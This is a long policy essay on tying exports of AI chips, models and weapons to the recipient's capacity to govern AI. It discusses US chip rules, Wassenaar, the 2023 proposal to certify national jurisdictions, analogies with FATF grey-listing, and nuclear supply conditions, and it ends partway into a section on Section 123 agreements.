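# Export controls conditioned on the recipient's capacity to govern AI

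## What the proposal asks and how export licensing works

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, to whom and on what terms. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Artificial intelligence came under export controls mainly through hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the chips used to train and run the largest AI models, and successive administrations have since rewritten those restrictions several times.

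A more demanding proposal has developed alongside these restrictions, under which states and companies would transfer advanced AI only to recipients able to govern it. The recipient might be a government, an armed force or a firm, and the transfer might consist of chips, a trained model, an account on a model someone else runs, or a weapon that contains AI. Before a transfer, the recipient would have to show that it could protect what it received, keep it from parties the supplier had excluded, and use it lawfully under people with the power to stop that use. A recipient that fell short might receive less, receive it under supervision, or have to wait. The proposal has no single founding text. Parts of it appear in a 2023 plan to certify national jurisdictions, in US chip rules since 2025, and in nuclear and arms-transfer practice that is decades older.

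The recipient has to show governance capacity, which means a demonstrated ability to secure an AI system, keep it from unauthorised parties, and direct its use under law and effective oversight. These abilities often do not occur together.

### Capacity, intention and promise

Security capacity is the ability to prevent theft, intrusion and tampering. A data-centre operator has it if neither a skilled intruder nor a bribed employee can steal a copy of the model. Diversion control is the ability to stop an item, or its use, from passing to an unauthorised person or purpose through resale, re-export or remote use. A server distributor has it if it knows where each machine it sold is and can recognise a customer who is buying for a blacklisted firm. Use governance is the recipient's ability to keep its own use lawful, tested and supervised. An army has it if its lawyers review a new targeting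 system before soldiers rely on it, its engineers test the system in the conditions where it will operate, and its commanders can switch it off. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to carry out this kind of legal review for new weapons.

A supplier who judges that a recipient "has capacity" has to specify what the recipient is able to do, because keeping a model secure and using it responsibly are separate abilities. An intelligence service might guard a model well and use it to track dissidents, while a hospital network might use the same model carefully but run it on servers that any competent hacker could enter. American chip rules have dealt mostly with security and diversion, while arms-transfer practice comes closer to addressing how recipients use what they receive.

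Capacity is also distinct from intention. A state might have a customs service that can trace re-exported chips, but ministers who tell it not to look because the resale trade is profitable. Another state might sincerely want every chip to stay where it was delivered, but employ only two inspectors for forty data centres. A government assurance, the formal undertaking that one government gives another about security, use or re-export, establishes neither capacity nor intention. A minister can sign one before anyone has hired the inspectors needed to fulfil it. It still gives the supplier grounds for complaint and for cutting off later deliveries, but it is weak evidence of what the recipient can do.

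### How a government decides on a licence

A licence is a government's permission for a particular transfer. Transfers include exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, changes of hands within a country, and any grant of access that the supplier state treats as needing permission. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the United States divides responsibility for these controls. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury runs financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles dual-use items and less sensitive military goods, which is why BIS writes the rules on AI chips.

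An exporter begins by classifying the item. Governments publish control lists that describe goods, software and technology by technical specification, and the American list gives each entry a code: 3A090 for advanced AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this measure in place of an earlier one, "bits x TOPS", after companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". The formula is

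TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. For a larger quantity, BIS has applicants add up the TPP of every chip. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips uses a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

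Once classification has settled which rules apply, the exporter considers the destination and the buyer. Some items need a licence for nearly every country and others for only a few. End-user controls apply to particular recipients. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, institutions and people whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, and anyone supplying them needs a licence. End-use controls apply to the item's purpose. They are often called catch-all controls because they cover items that appear on no list, if the exporter knows, or the government tells it, that the item is meant for a prohibited use. The international standard for catch-all controls is fairly narrow. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo, according to a 2026 analysis by Kolja Brockmann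 for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, of how export controls apply to algorithms, training data and models. National law can go further. In October 2022 BIS added an end-use control on the making of advanced chips in China, and Bulgaria can require authorisation for unlisted items under four articles of the EU's dual-use regulation, according to a 2026 notice in the Official Journal of the European Union.

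If a licence is necessary, officials review the application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case judgement. For example, in January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include Nvidia's H200. To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter had to certify, among other things, that American customers would face no delay, that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and that the recipient would screen its own customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The application also had to describe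 the recipient's physical security and list remote users from eight places, including Russia and Iran.

This is already a partial test of governance capacity. An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must confirm the chip's specifications before export, but the rule requires no independent examiner for the recipient's customer screening. For that, BIS starts from the exporter's certification that the recipient *will* screen its customers. The rule adds that BIS will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the exporter's certifications, by any method it thinks appropriate. The rule's summary refers to a recipient that "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures", which describes existing capacity, while the certification on screening is closer to a promise.

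Approval usually comes with conditions, such as a ban on re-export without new permission. After delivery, the supplier checks where the item is and how the recipient uses it, which is called end-use monitoring. Officials may visit the site and compare serial numbers, or the government may make the exporter responsible for the checks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule, a company that supplies chips to a foreign data centre must obtain information about the centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them.

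Other governments have fewer of these tools. CSIS found that American allies could generally add items to their control lists on their own authority, but that their powers over particular recipients were much weaker. The EU and its member states had no equivalent of the Entity List and had to use sanctions law instead. Japan's list covered only parties involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Officials in these countries can still consider the recipient when deciding whether to license a listed item, but they may have no legal basis for applying a recipient-based test to unlisted items, which include many AI models.

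### Four kinds of transfer

How much a supplier needs to know before an export depends on what it can monitor and take back afterwards, which varies greatly among the things people call "AI exports".

Hosted access, in which the provider keeps the model or chips and the customer uses them over a network, leaves the supplier with the most control. A company that hosts a model knows which account is using it and how heavily, can read the requests unless its contract forbids that, and can close the account in minutes. A company that rents out bare chips knows less. It knows who its tenant is and how many machines the tenant uses, but may not know what the tenant is training on them. The weakness in both cases is that the account holder may be acting for someone else. Lawyers also dispute whether hosted access is an export at all.

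Inspectors can count chips, but once the chips are abroad, the supplier cannot see what computations they perform and has no practical way to recall them. It can withhold further shipments, repairs and software support. The law can also impose new requirements on chips already exported. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new American authorisation if the centre later begins to provide more than the threshold amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. This gives the United States a right to object, but its effect depends on someone noticing the change and on the operator wanting to keep buying American chips.

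An AI-enabled weapon or targeting system falls somewhere between, depending on how the supplier built it. If the system needs the supplier's servers, or regular retraining as the enemy changes its equipment, the supplier keeps some leverage and may see some of the data. If it runs on its own hardware in the field, the supplier learns only what the buyer chooses to report. Withholding spare parts or ammunition works slowly, and a government at war has strong reasons to keep using what it has.

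A supplier keeps almost no control over model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, after transferring them. Whoever holds the file can run the model, copy it and retrain it, including to strip out its safeguards, without the supplier seeing any of this. The original transfer may also go unnoticed. SIPRI observes that transfers of software and technology over a network are much less visible to the authorities than shipments, so enforcement has to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics. The United States first placed export controls on the weights of certain closed models in January 2025 and removed them in November 2026.

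Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that restrictions on weights were largely futile, because attackers can query a hosted model and train an imitation on its answers without ever obtaining the weights. Hosted access is therefore not fully secure, but it is still easier to control than exported weights. Copying by query takes time and leaves traces in the provider's logs, and a provider that notices can shut the account. Exported weights cannot be recalled, so any judgement of the recipient's security has to be right before the file leaves.

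### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its fit with AI models

Most national control lists for dual-use goods and conventional arms draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and succeeded the committee through which Western states had coordinated their embargoes during the Cold War. Forty-two states take part, including the United States, most of the EU, Japan, India and Russia, but not China. The participants agree on a list of dual-use items and a list of munitions, and each state then writes them into its own law. Canada's dual-use list, published by Global Affairs Canada, reproduces Wassenaar's general note on technology almost word for word.

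Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), each state alone decides whether to allow or refuse a transfer. Participants tell one another about refusals, but a refusal by one does not bind the rest. For sensitive items, a state that approves a sale which another participant refused within the past three years must notify the others, preferably within 30 days. The text also rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states. It provides for judging a state's ability to contribute to the arrangement's purposes only when that state applies to join, and has no comparable test for a state that wants to buy.

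Every change to the lists needs consensus. CSIS estimated that adding an entry can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. The European Commission (2025) attributed the difficulty of reaching agreement to Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine. EU states have responded by adding entries of their own. The EU list of 19 November 2026, which National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) summarises, covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, and data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions revised entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed-survey equipment, but none for AI models.

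Export controls can still cover a model indirectly, as "software" or "technology" connected with another listed item. SIPRI's analysis examines the legal tests for this, which are poorly suited to models.

Software is controlled if it has been "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for that item, which the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The drafters had in mind technology such as turbine-blade designs, where a specific drawing makes a particular engine possible. A basic machine-learning algorithm makes many products possible without being peculiarly responsible for any of them, so Brockmann concludes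 that in most cases it would not be controlled, even where the finished model would be.

Training data and finished models are less clear-cut. Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose in the stages of development. Raw images reveal little, but how someone selects and labels them begins to show what the model is for. A set of thermal images of armoured vehicles, labelled by type and angle for a missile's seeker, would be a strong candidate for control. Arms makers often commission such proprietary data, which helps the licensing officer. The method fails with general-purpose models, which may show no sign of a military purpose at export. Their developers did not design them for a particular weapon, and a customer can adapt one to military work after the sale. In 2024, Khlaaf and colleagues described commercial laboratories already working with armed forces to retrain general models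 on military data for intelligence and targeting.

The public-domain exemption leaves a wider gap. Wassenaar's controls do not apply to software or technology that its owner has made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction. On a natural reading, this exempts model weights that a developer posts for anyone to download and pass on, however capable the model is. Even if the controls did apply, there would be no recipient to assess, because the developer does not choose who downloads the model.

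Catch-all controls only partly fill these gaps, because the common international standard applies them to military uses only where the destination is under an arms embargo. If an army under no embargo buys a general-purpose model to help it choose targets, the controls do not apply unless national law goes further.

Even if the law covered that sale, the licensing officer would still need grounds for refusing it, and SIPRI finds a gap in the norms that would provide them. Treaties and supplier regimes give clear guidance on when to refuse exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For conventional arms, the Arms Trade Treaty and the Geneva Conventions focus on the risk of grave violations of human rights and the laws of war. Neither specifies which military or security uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify refusal. States have argued for years about autonomy in weapons,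 software that selects targets, such as Israel's Lavender system, and tools that advise commanders, without agreeing on a common licensing rule for any of them. Agreement is difficult partly because the older prohibitions apply to kinds of weapon, while the same AI model may be used to sort supply requests in one headquarters and rank people for attack in another.

Brockmann's remedies include public statements by governments on which end uses should trigger control, shared guidance on the terms "required" and "specially designed", and new control-list entries for technologies such as facial recognition. He also suggests wider military end-use controls for high-risk destinations and end users. This suggestion is the closest to the proposal because it would make controls depend on who is buying.

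### From the item to the recipient

Export control lists classify items regardless of who buys them. Under the EU's list, a chip with a TPP of 6,000 is controlled whether the buyer is a cancer institute or a missile bureau. The buyer matters only when the exporter seeks permission, and even then officials often go by the recipient's identity. For example, the EU's standing authorisation lets exporters make eligible shipments to Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and a few other countries without an individual licence. This authorisation is based on confidence in those countries and doesn't require an inspection of the buyer's computing facilities.

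The November 2026 rule goes further in considering the recipient. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule's licence trigger "turns on the end customer", so exporters have to look beyond the data centre that takes delivery to the companies that will use its computing power. They mainly check where those companies and their parents have their headquarters. A data centre in Norway that provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP needs a licence for its next chips, however well it is run. That requirement does not cover a poorly secured centre with no such customer.

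A recipient's capacity matters at one point in the rule. If a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its checks on customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, and the sale needs a licence. The presumption applies even if the operator is honest and just has poor records.

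## The 2023 proposal to certify national jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify states that had adopted international safety rules for AI and could enforce them. The November 2026 rule, by contrast, sorts customers mainly by where they have their headquarters. Under the 2023 proposal, certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified ones and could refuse to sell them chips. The paper's twelve authors worked at Oxford, Columbia, Microsoft and several research institutes. They wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Governments have not created the IAIO, so the evidence on how it might work comes mostly from the aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies it was modelled on.

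### How a state would earn the certificate

The authors assumed that countries with leading AI companies would already be regulating those companies. Regulators there would share their methods with other governments and encourage them to set up similar agencies. A group of aligned states would then found the IAIO, whose staff would write minimum standards with national regulators and companies. The authors expected governments to agree most easily on threats to public safety from the most capable general-purpose models, so the standards would start with those. Each government could set its own rules on privacy, where the EU, the United States and China already differed.

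A state seeking certification would have to show that it had written the standards into its law and that its agencies could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues left the content of the standards open but sketched one version in which the state would run three licensing schemes.

One scheme would license individual models whose training used more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Before training, the developer would tell the regulator what data, hardware and procedures it planned to use, and either the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the dangers. The regulator would need a technical way to check that the training ran on the declared hardware. It would also control access to the finished model, and could order measures against copying the weights or retraining the model for forbidden purposes.

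Companies that trained large models would need their own licence, based on their security, compliance record and care in sharing models. The last scheme would cover data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for each of these chips they bought, protect the models on their machines against theft, and turn away unlicensed developers. They would also have to report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes.

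The example thresholds are fairly consistent with one another. A thousand Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical peak would perform 10^24 operations in about a month. Their combined TPP would be about 15.8 million, above the 12 million at which the American rule of November 2026 begins to restrict remote access.

These licences would test security capacity and diversion control in some detail, and use governance in less. They would regulate what companies may release and to whom, but would not separately test how a ministry used a licensed model it had bought.

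Many governments could not staff such a system. The IAIO would offer to monitor companies on their behalf, while the home state would impose any penalties. Besides saving money, this might make the results more believable. The proposal quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his agency's inspections to a lift company's and said that a notice that the building's owner had checked the lift might not be as credible. Outside monitoring also changes what a certificate means, since a state that relied on the IAIO's inspectors would have shown that it could punish offenders but would still lack the technical skill to find them.

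### What certification would be worth

The main penalty for remaining uncertified would be the loss of customers. Certified states would allow the import or sale of an AI product only if every jurisdiction in its supply chain held a certificate. A hospital in a certified country could not buy diagnostic software from an uncertified country, or from a certified country if the software ran on an uncertified country's model. If most large markets adopted the rule, any government that hoped to sell AI abroad would have a commercial reason to qualify.

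Customs officers would find this rule hard to apply. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they look to the timber trade for a method. Nobody can tell from a plank whether it came from a well-managed forest, so the Forest Stewardship Council's system certifies the companies that handle the wood on its way to the buyer. Developers can mark digital files to record their origin, but the mark stays with the file, so a gearbox designed with an uncertified model would show no trace of it.

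Certified states could also choose to export chips, models and other inputs only to other certified states. This optional measure is the part of the plan closest to an export control based on governance capacity. The certificate was expected to be necessary for such exports but not to guarantee them, because governments would go on restricting chips for other reasons. A state might therefore pass the audit and still find the United States unwilling to sell to it. Access to chips already depends heavily on alliances. Under the American chip rule of January 2025, a small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

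A stricter version would require each state to write both trade restrictions into its own law before it could obtain a certificate. International sanctions are often weak because each government would like another to bear the cost of punishing an offender. Under this version, the bans would apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its own law and risk its certificate. By the paper's own account, states would find this version harder to agree on, and if a few large markets left, others might follow.

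They also argue that both restrictions are compatible with world trade law. The main treaties let states take measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as these are not disguised protectionism, and contain a separate exception for essential security interests.

### Why states, and why only civilian AI

Trager and colleagues preferred certifying states to having an international body inspect AI companies directly, as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, largely because of the risk to technical secrets. To judge whether a leading model is safe, an inspector may need to know how the company trained it, and could pass that knowledge to a rival firm or government. Under certification, each country's officials would inspect its own companies, and the IAIO would examine the officials' work. Trager and colleagues also expected national agencies to act faster than an international body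 that had to refer violations to the UN Security Council.

The standards might still reveal some secrets. If a company discovered how to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the licensing threshold should fall, but explaining why would alert competitors to the discovery. The proposal borrows a partial remedy from the IAEA, which began using intelligence from member states after the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency restricted the material to a few staff, who signed non-disclosure agreements. A state could also recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, although other governments might find that less persuasive. Even with these measures, according to the proposal, leading states could be expected to withhold some information that good standards would require.

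The plan covers only civilian AI, which the authors define as all AI except systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. In 2023 private companies were developing most of the leading models. US firms had invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Governments were already discussing civilian rules, and the authors did not want to delay those rules until countries agreed on arms control, which is slow and often fails. They hoped that civilian standards would indirectly influence armed forces, which buy much of their technology from commercial suppliers.

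The military exemption is a serious weakness in a test of who should receive AI. A government could avoid IAIO oversight of a project by moving it into the defence ministry. Chips exported to a certified state could then be used in that project without violating the civilian standards. The state also would not risk its certificate by letting its army use untested software to choose targets.

### Aviation and shipping audits

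The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each state supervises its airlines, airports and air navigation services. It publishes the results but leaves enforcement to national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) independently assesses whether a foreign government meets ICAO's standards, and can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States if it does not. China and the EU have related policies.

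The test applies to the regulator, so a careful airline can lose its routes when its government supervises badly. Jurisdictional certification would have the same effect on AI companies. A data centre in an uncertified country could not buy chips even if its security and records were good. A careless one in a certified country could keep buying them until its regulator caught it.

ICAO also helps states improve. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. The IAIO would offer similar help, so an audit could lead to better regulation as well as a refusal.

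The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has a similar role in shipping. It audits member states against its standards but cannot punish them itself. Ports in other countries can detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short on key standards, and other ships that use that state's ports may face inspections and delays.

Trager and colleagues cite aviation's safety record as grounds for confidence. There were 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, when airlines carried many thousands of times more passengers. This is weak evidence for audits in particular, because aircraft, engines and navigation improved enormously over the same period and ICAO began its mandatory audits of member states only in 1999. Enforcement is also easier in aviation and shipping, because the receiving state can refuse to let a plane land or a ship dock. A customer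 can reach a foreign AI model over the internet without passing a comparable checkpoint.

### Anti-money-laundering reviews

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) provides better evidence because it publishes grades for most of the world. The G7 countries created it to set standards against money laundering. It had 39 members in April 2022, and nine regional bodies apply the same standards elsewhere. In a "mutual evaluation", experts from several governments review another country's system and grade its written law separately from how well the system works in practice.

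Reviewers grade a country's written law on each of the 40 FATF recommendations, on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. They might check, for example, whether the law requires banks to identify their customers. They also give 11 grades for effectiveness, from high to low, each for a result that a working system should achieve. For these, the country has to show that its supervisors, police and courts act on the risks it faces. A country whose prosecutors never use its money-laundering statute could get a good grade for law and a poor one for effectiveness.

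The two sets of grades differ widely. FATF (2022) published these averages for the 120 jurisdictions it and its partners had reviewed since 2013:

| Jurisdictions | Written law: share of grades in the top two ranks | Effectiveness: share of grades in the top two ranks |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other members of regional bodies | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

Trager and colleagues cite the 76 per cent figure, up from 36 per cent in 2012, as evidence that this kind of regime works, but they leave out the 21 per cent figure. The gap between having laws and applying them was also wide in particular fields. For example, about half the countries had adequate laws on disclosing who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent applied them effectively. FATF complained that many governments took a "tick box" approach, passing laws without attending to results.

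The timing of the preparations supports that complaint. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their assessment of money-laundering risks in the year before the reviewers' visit. The approaching review evidently prompted countries to finish their assessments, but officials had little time to act on the findings before the visit.

An audit that checked only a country's AI laws would probably certify many states that could not enforce them. A parliament can copy a licensing statute in a few months, but an agency needs years to recruit people who can tell whether a developer has misreported a training run. The 2023 plan asks for proof of enforcement and mentions FATF's 11 outcomes as a model. If AI regulators performed like financial ones, a demanding test would at first exclude most of the world, including many rich countries. According to FATF (2026), its latest round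 of reviews puts more emphasis on results.

### What grey-listing does

A country can come under special review if it receives twenty or more grades in the bottom two ranks for written law, or six or more "low" grades for effectiveness. If the weaknesses are serious, FATF may then name the country publicly. A country on FATF's *grey list* (2026) has promised to correct its deficiencies by agreed dates and reports on its progress. The separate blacklist contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in November 2026. FATF calls on other states to apply stricter checks to all three, and countermeasures to Iran and North Korea.

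The grey list does not formally restrict transactions. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), it does not require American banks to apply enhanced checks to every customer with a link to a listed country. Banks and investors may still withdraw from listed countries, either to save on compliance costs or because they treat the list as a quick guide to risk.

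Economists have had trouble measuring this reaction because countries land on the list for having weak institutions, which deter investors anyway. Several early studies found little or no effect. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, examined 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, using a machine-learning method to choose which other influences to control for. They estimated that when a country joined the list, capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, and foreign direct investment alone fell by 3 per cent of GDP.

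Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated a much smaller loss of inflows, between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from adjustments that banks had already made during the evaluation, partly by comparing flows immediately before and after FATF published its decision. Even this loss is considerable for a public warning with no legal force. The losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies and on countries more open to trade. When FATF removed a country from the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

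It is less clear how much the pressure improves governance. By 2022 FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and over 60 of them had made the required changes and left the process. More recently, allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the country joined the list in October 2024 and left two years later, after strengthening bank supervision, improving access to company-ownership records and increasing investigations and prosecutions. FATF sent a team to verify the changes before removing the country.

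That record suggests governments respond to listing, at least by completing the plans they have agreed with FATF. It does not show that criminals launder less money. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results concern financial flows, not reductions in crime. They also cite a 2025 study by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance while imposing real costs on them.

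The poorest countries have the most trouble meeting the standard. Reviewers rated 84 per cent of outcomes in the least developed countries as low in effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. FATF has responded by agreeing to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). An AI certifier would face the same choice between lowering its demands and excluding states that want to comply but cannot yet. The IAIO's offer to inspect companies on behalf of these states would help only if someone paid for the inspections.

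### Chips for Peace and the global compute regime

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a similar scheme centred on the supply of chips. Member states would regulate dangerous frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and prevent non-members from undermining either commitment. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because together they controlled most of the chip supply chain, but most states willing to keep the commitments could join.

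O'Keefe's proposal makes access to frontier hardware and software conditional on continued membership of an international organisation. The organisation would issue standards and its experts would inspect members' compliance, while members also reviewed one another. A state that broke its commitments would risk expulsion and the loss of that access. O'Keefe, like Trager and colleagues, thinks governments are too protective of their sovereignty to let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. He differs from them by making the denial of chips essential to the agreement and by obliging the states that gain most from AI to help the others, perhaps through subsidised access to models, computing capacity for running them, or cash.

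This obligation is partly a response to nuclear history, in which many developing countries felt that the promised benefits of atomic energy had fallen short. It also creates a risk that a member could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe recognised this risk and called for forms of help that would be robust to a recipient's defection, but did not specify how to design them. Hosted access would meet this requirement better than weights, because the provider could end it.

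*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) tied the main condition to the size of the training run. Its "Compute Pause Button" would halt training above a computing threshold worldwide. The paper mentioned 10^25 FLOP as a possible initial ceiling for a single run and 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, as a limit on a cluster's capacity. A cluster of that size running at 40 per cent of its peak would reach the single-run ceiling in about three days.

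Governments would enforce the limit through devices built into the chips, a registry that tracked them, checks on buyers, export controls and production quotas. The checks would mainly establish who the buyers were and whether they could gather enough chips to exceed the limit. The argument for the limit was that nobody could reliably predict the failures of very advanced models, whereas computation could at least be measured. If that is right, certifying a regulator as competent offers little reassurance about the largest training runs, because even a competent regulator would not know what to test for. The limit would need constant revision, as would the 2023 plan's model threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

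### If China supplies the uncertified states

A refusal to sell chips matters only if the excluded state cannot buy them elsewhere. O'Keefe conceded that his scheme would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent semiconductor industry and remained outside the scheme. How close China is to building one is disputed. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, an advocacy paper that calls for a complete ban on advanced chip sales to China, describes Chinese production as severely constrained and its chips as at least a generation behind. Christopher Cytera, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that export controls are counterproductive in the long run because they speed up the target's move to independence.

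Even with constrained production, China could supply chips to a few friendly governments. A data centre with a few thousand older chips would take a small share of China's chip output but could exceed the size at which the 2023 plan requires a licence. It could not compete with the largest training clusters, so the chip ban would still be some obstacle to states that wanted to build their own frontier models. The ban would do much less to stop them from using models built by others. Trager and colleagues observe that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more actors could use an advanced model if they obtained a copy.

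The import ban does not depend on a monopoly over chips, because a small country with Chinese hardware would still lose its customers in certified markets if those markets could trace its products. Applying the ban to China itself would be far more expensive, since importers would have to refuse a vast range of Chinese goods and services made with AI. Much therefore depends on whether China joins. The stricter version of the plan would require a certified China to withhold chips from uncertified states, but if China stayed out, it could supply those states and perhaps organise them into a bloc. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, an undated student comment in JOLT Digest, supports O'Keefe's scheme but warns of rival coalitions, and recommends admitting states that could become technologically independent even if they are not fully like-minded.

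Trager and colleagues acknowledged that this could be difficult. They noted that the nuclear powers had a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, whereas the permanent members of the UN Security Council have divergent interests in AI. They suggested that a smaller group might begin and admit others later. Allies would share technical information more readily and could move faster, but outsiders would have less reason to accept their standards as legitimate.

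### Who would audit the leading AI states

The IAIO would audit the United States and China on the same terms as everyone else, but it would have trouble judging how well they inspected their companies. Leading states would carry out these inspections themselves to keep technical secrets within their borders. An international auditor could read the law, count the inspectors and ask how they worked. Without access to the models or the companies' methods, it might be unable to tell whether the inspectors had missed a danger or been lenient with a national champion.

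O'Keefe saw a similar problem in his own scheme, which works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. National-security pressure could lead governments to favour their leading companies or to develop frontier systems themselves. The audit in the 2023 plan would often not cover systems that governments develop.

Leading states would also have more influence over the auditor. Trager and colleagues suggested reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, because these countries might otherwise refuse to take part. Other states, civil society and technical experts would also have seats. The proposal also allowed for national assessments like the FAA's, in which a leading state would check other countries itself. This would help if that state did not want to share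 its technical knowledge with the IAIO, but it would give the strongest states a second way to judge other countries.

FATF's experience suggests that peers can at least examine a powerful country. In October 2026 its members adopted an evaluation of the United States, with publication due in December. FATF members also average 43 per cent for effectiveness, which indicates that reviewers do not simply pass one another. It is harder to judge from the record whether peers can punish a powerful country. None of the nineteen countries that Kida and Paetzold found on the grey list in February 2021 belonged to the G7. That may be because G7 countries perform better, since FATF members do score higher than others, or because they have more influence, or both.

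An AI certifier would face greater difficulty. A chip ban does little harm to a country that designs its own chips, so the penalty would depend on other states' willingness to give up that country's AI products. If refused a certificate, the United States or China could also leave the scheme and take a large market with it, and the authors feared that such a departure could lead others to follow.

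## Nuclear supply: exports conditioned on safeguards and institutions

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed making the supply of AI depend on what the recipient state had in place to govern it. Nuclear suppliers have worked this way for about half a century, and their rules, unlike the 2023 plan, have been applied to real customers. The main rules are an American statute and a set of guidelines that 48 supplier governments apply through their own laws. Both now depend on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits every other party to forgoing nuclear weapons. They also depend on safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

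### Section 123 agreements

Before an American company can export a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel, the United States must have a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine conditions that an agreement with a state without nuclear weapons must meet.

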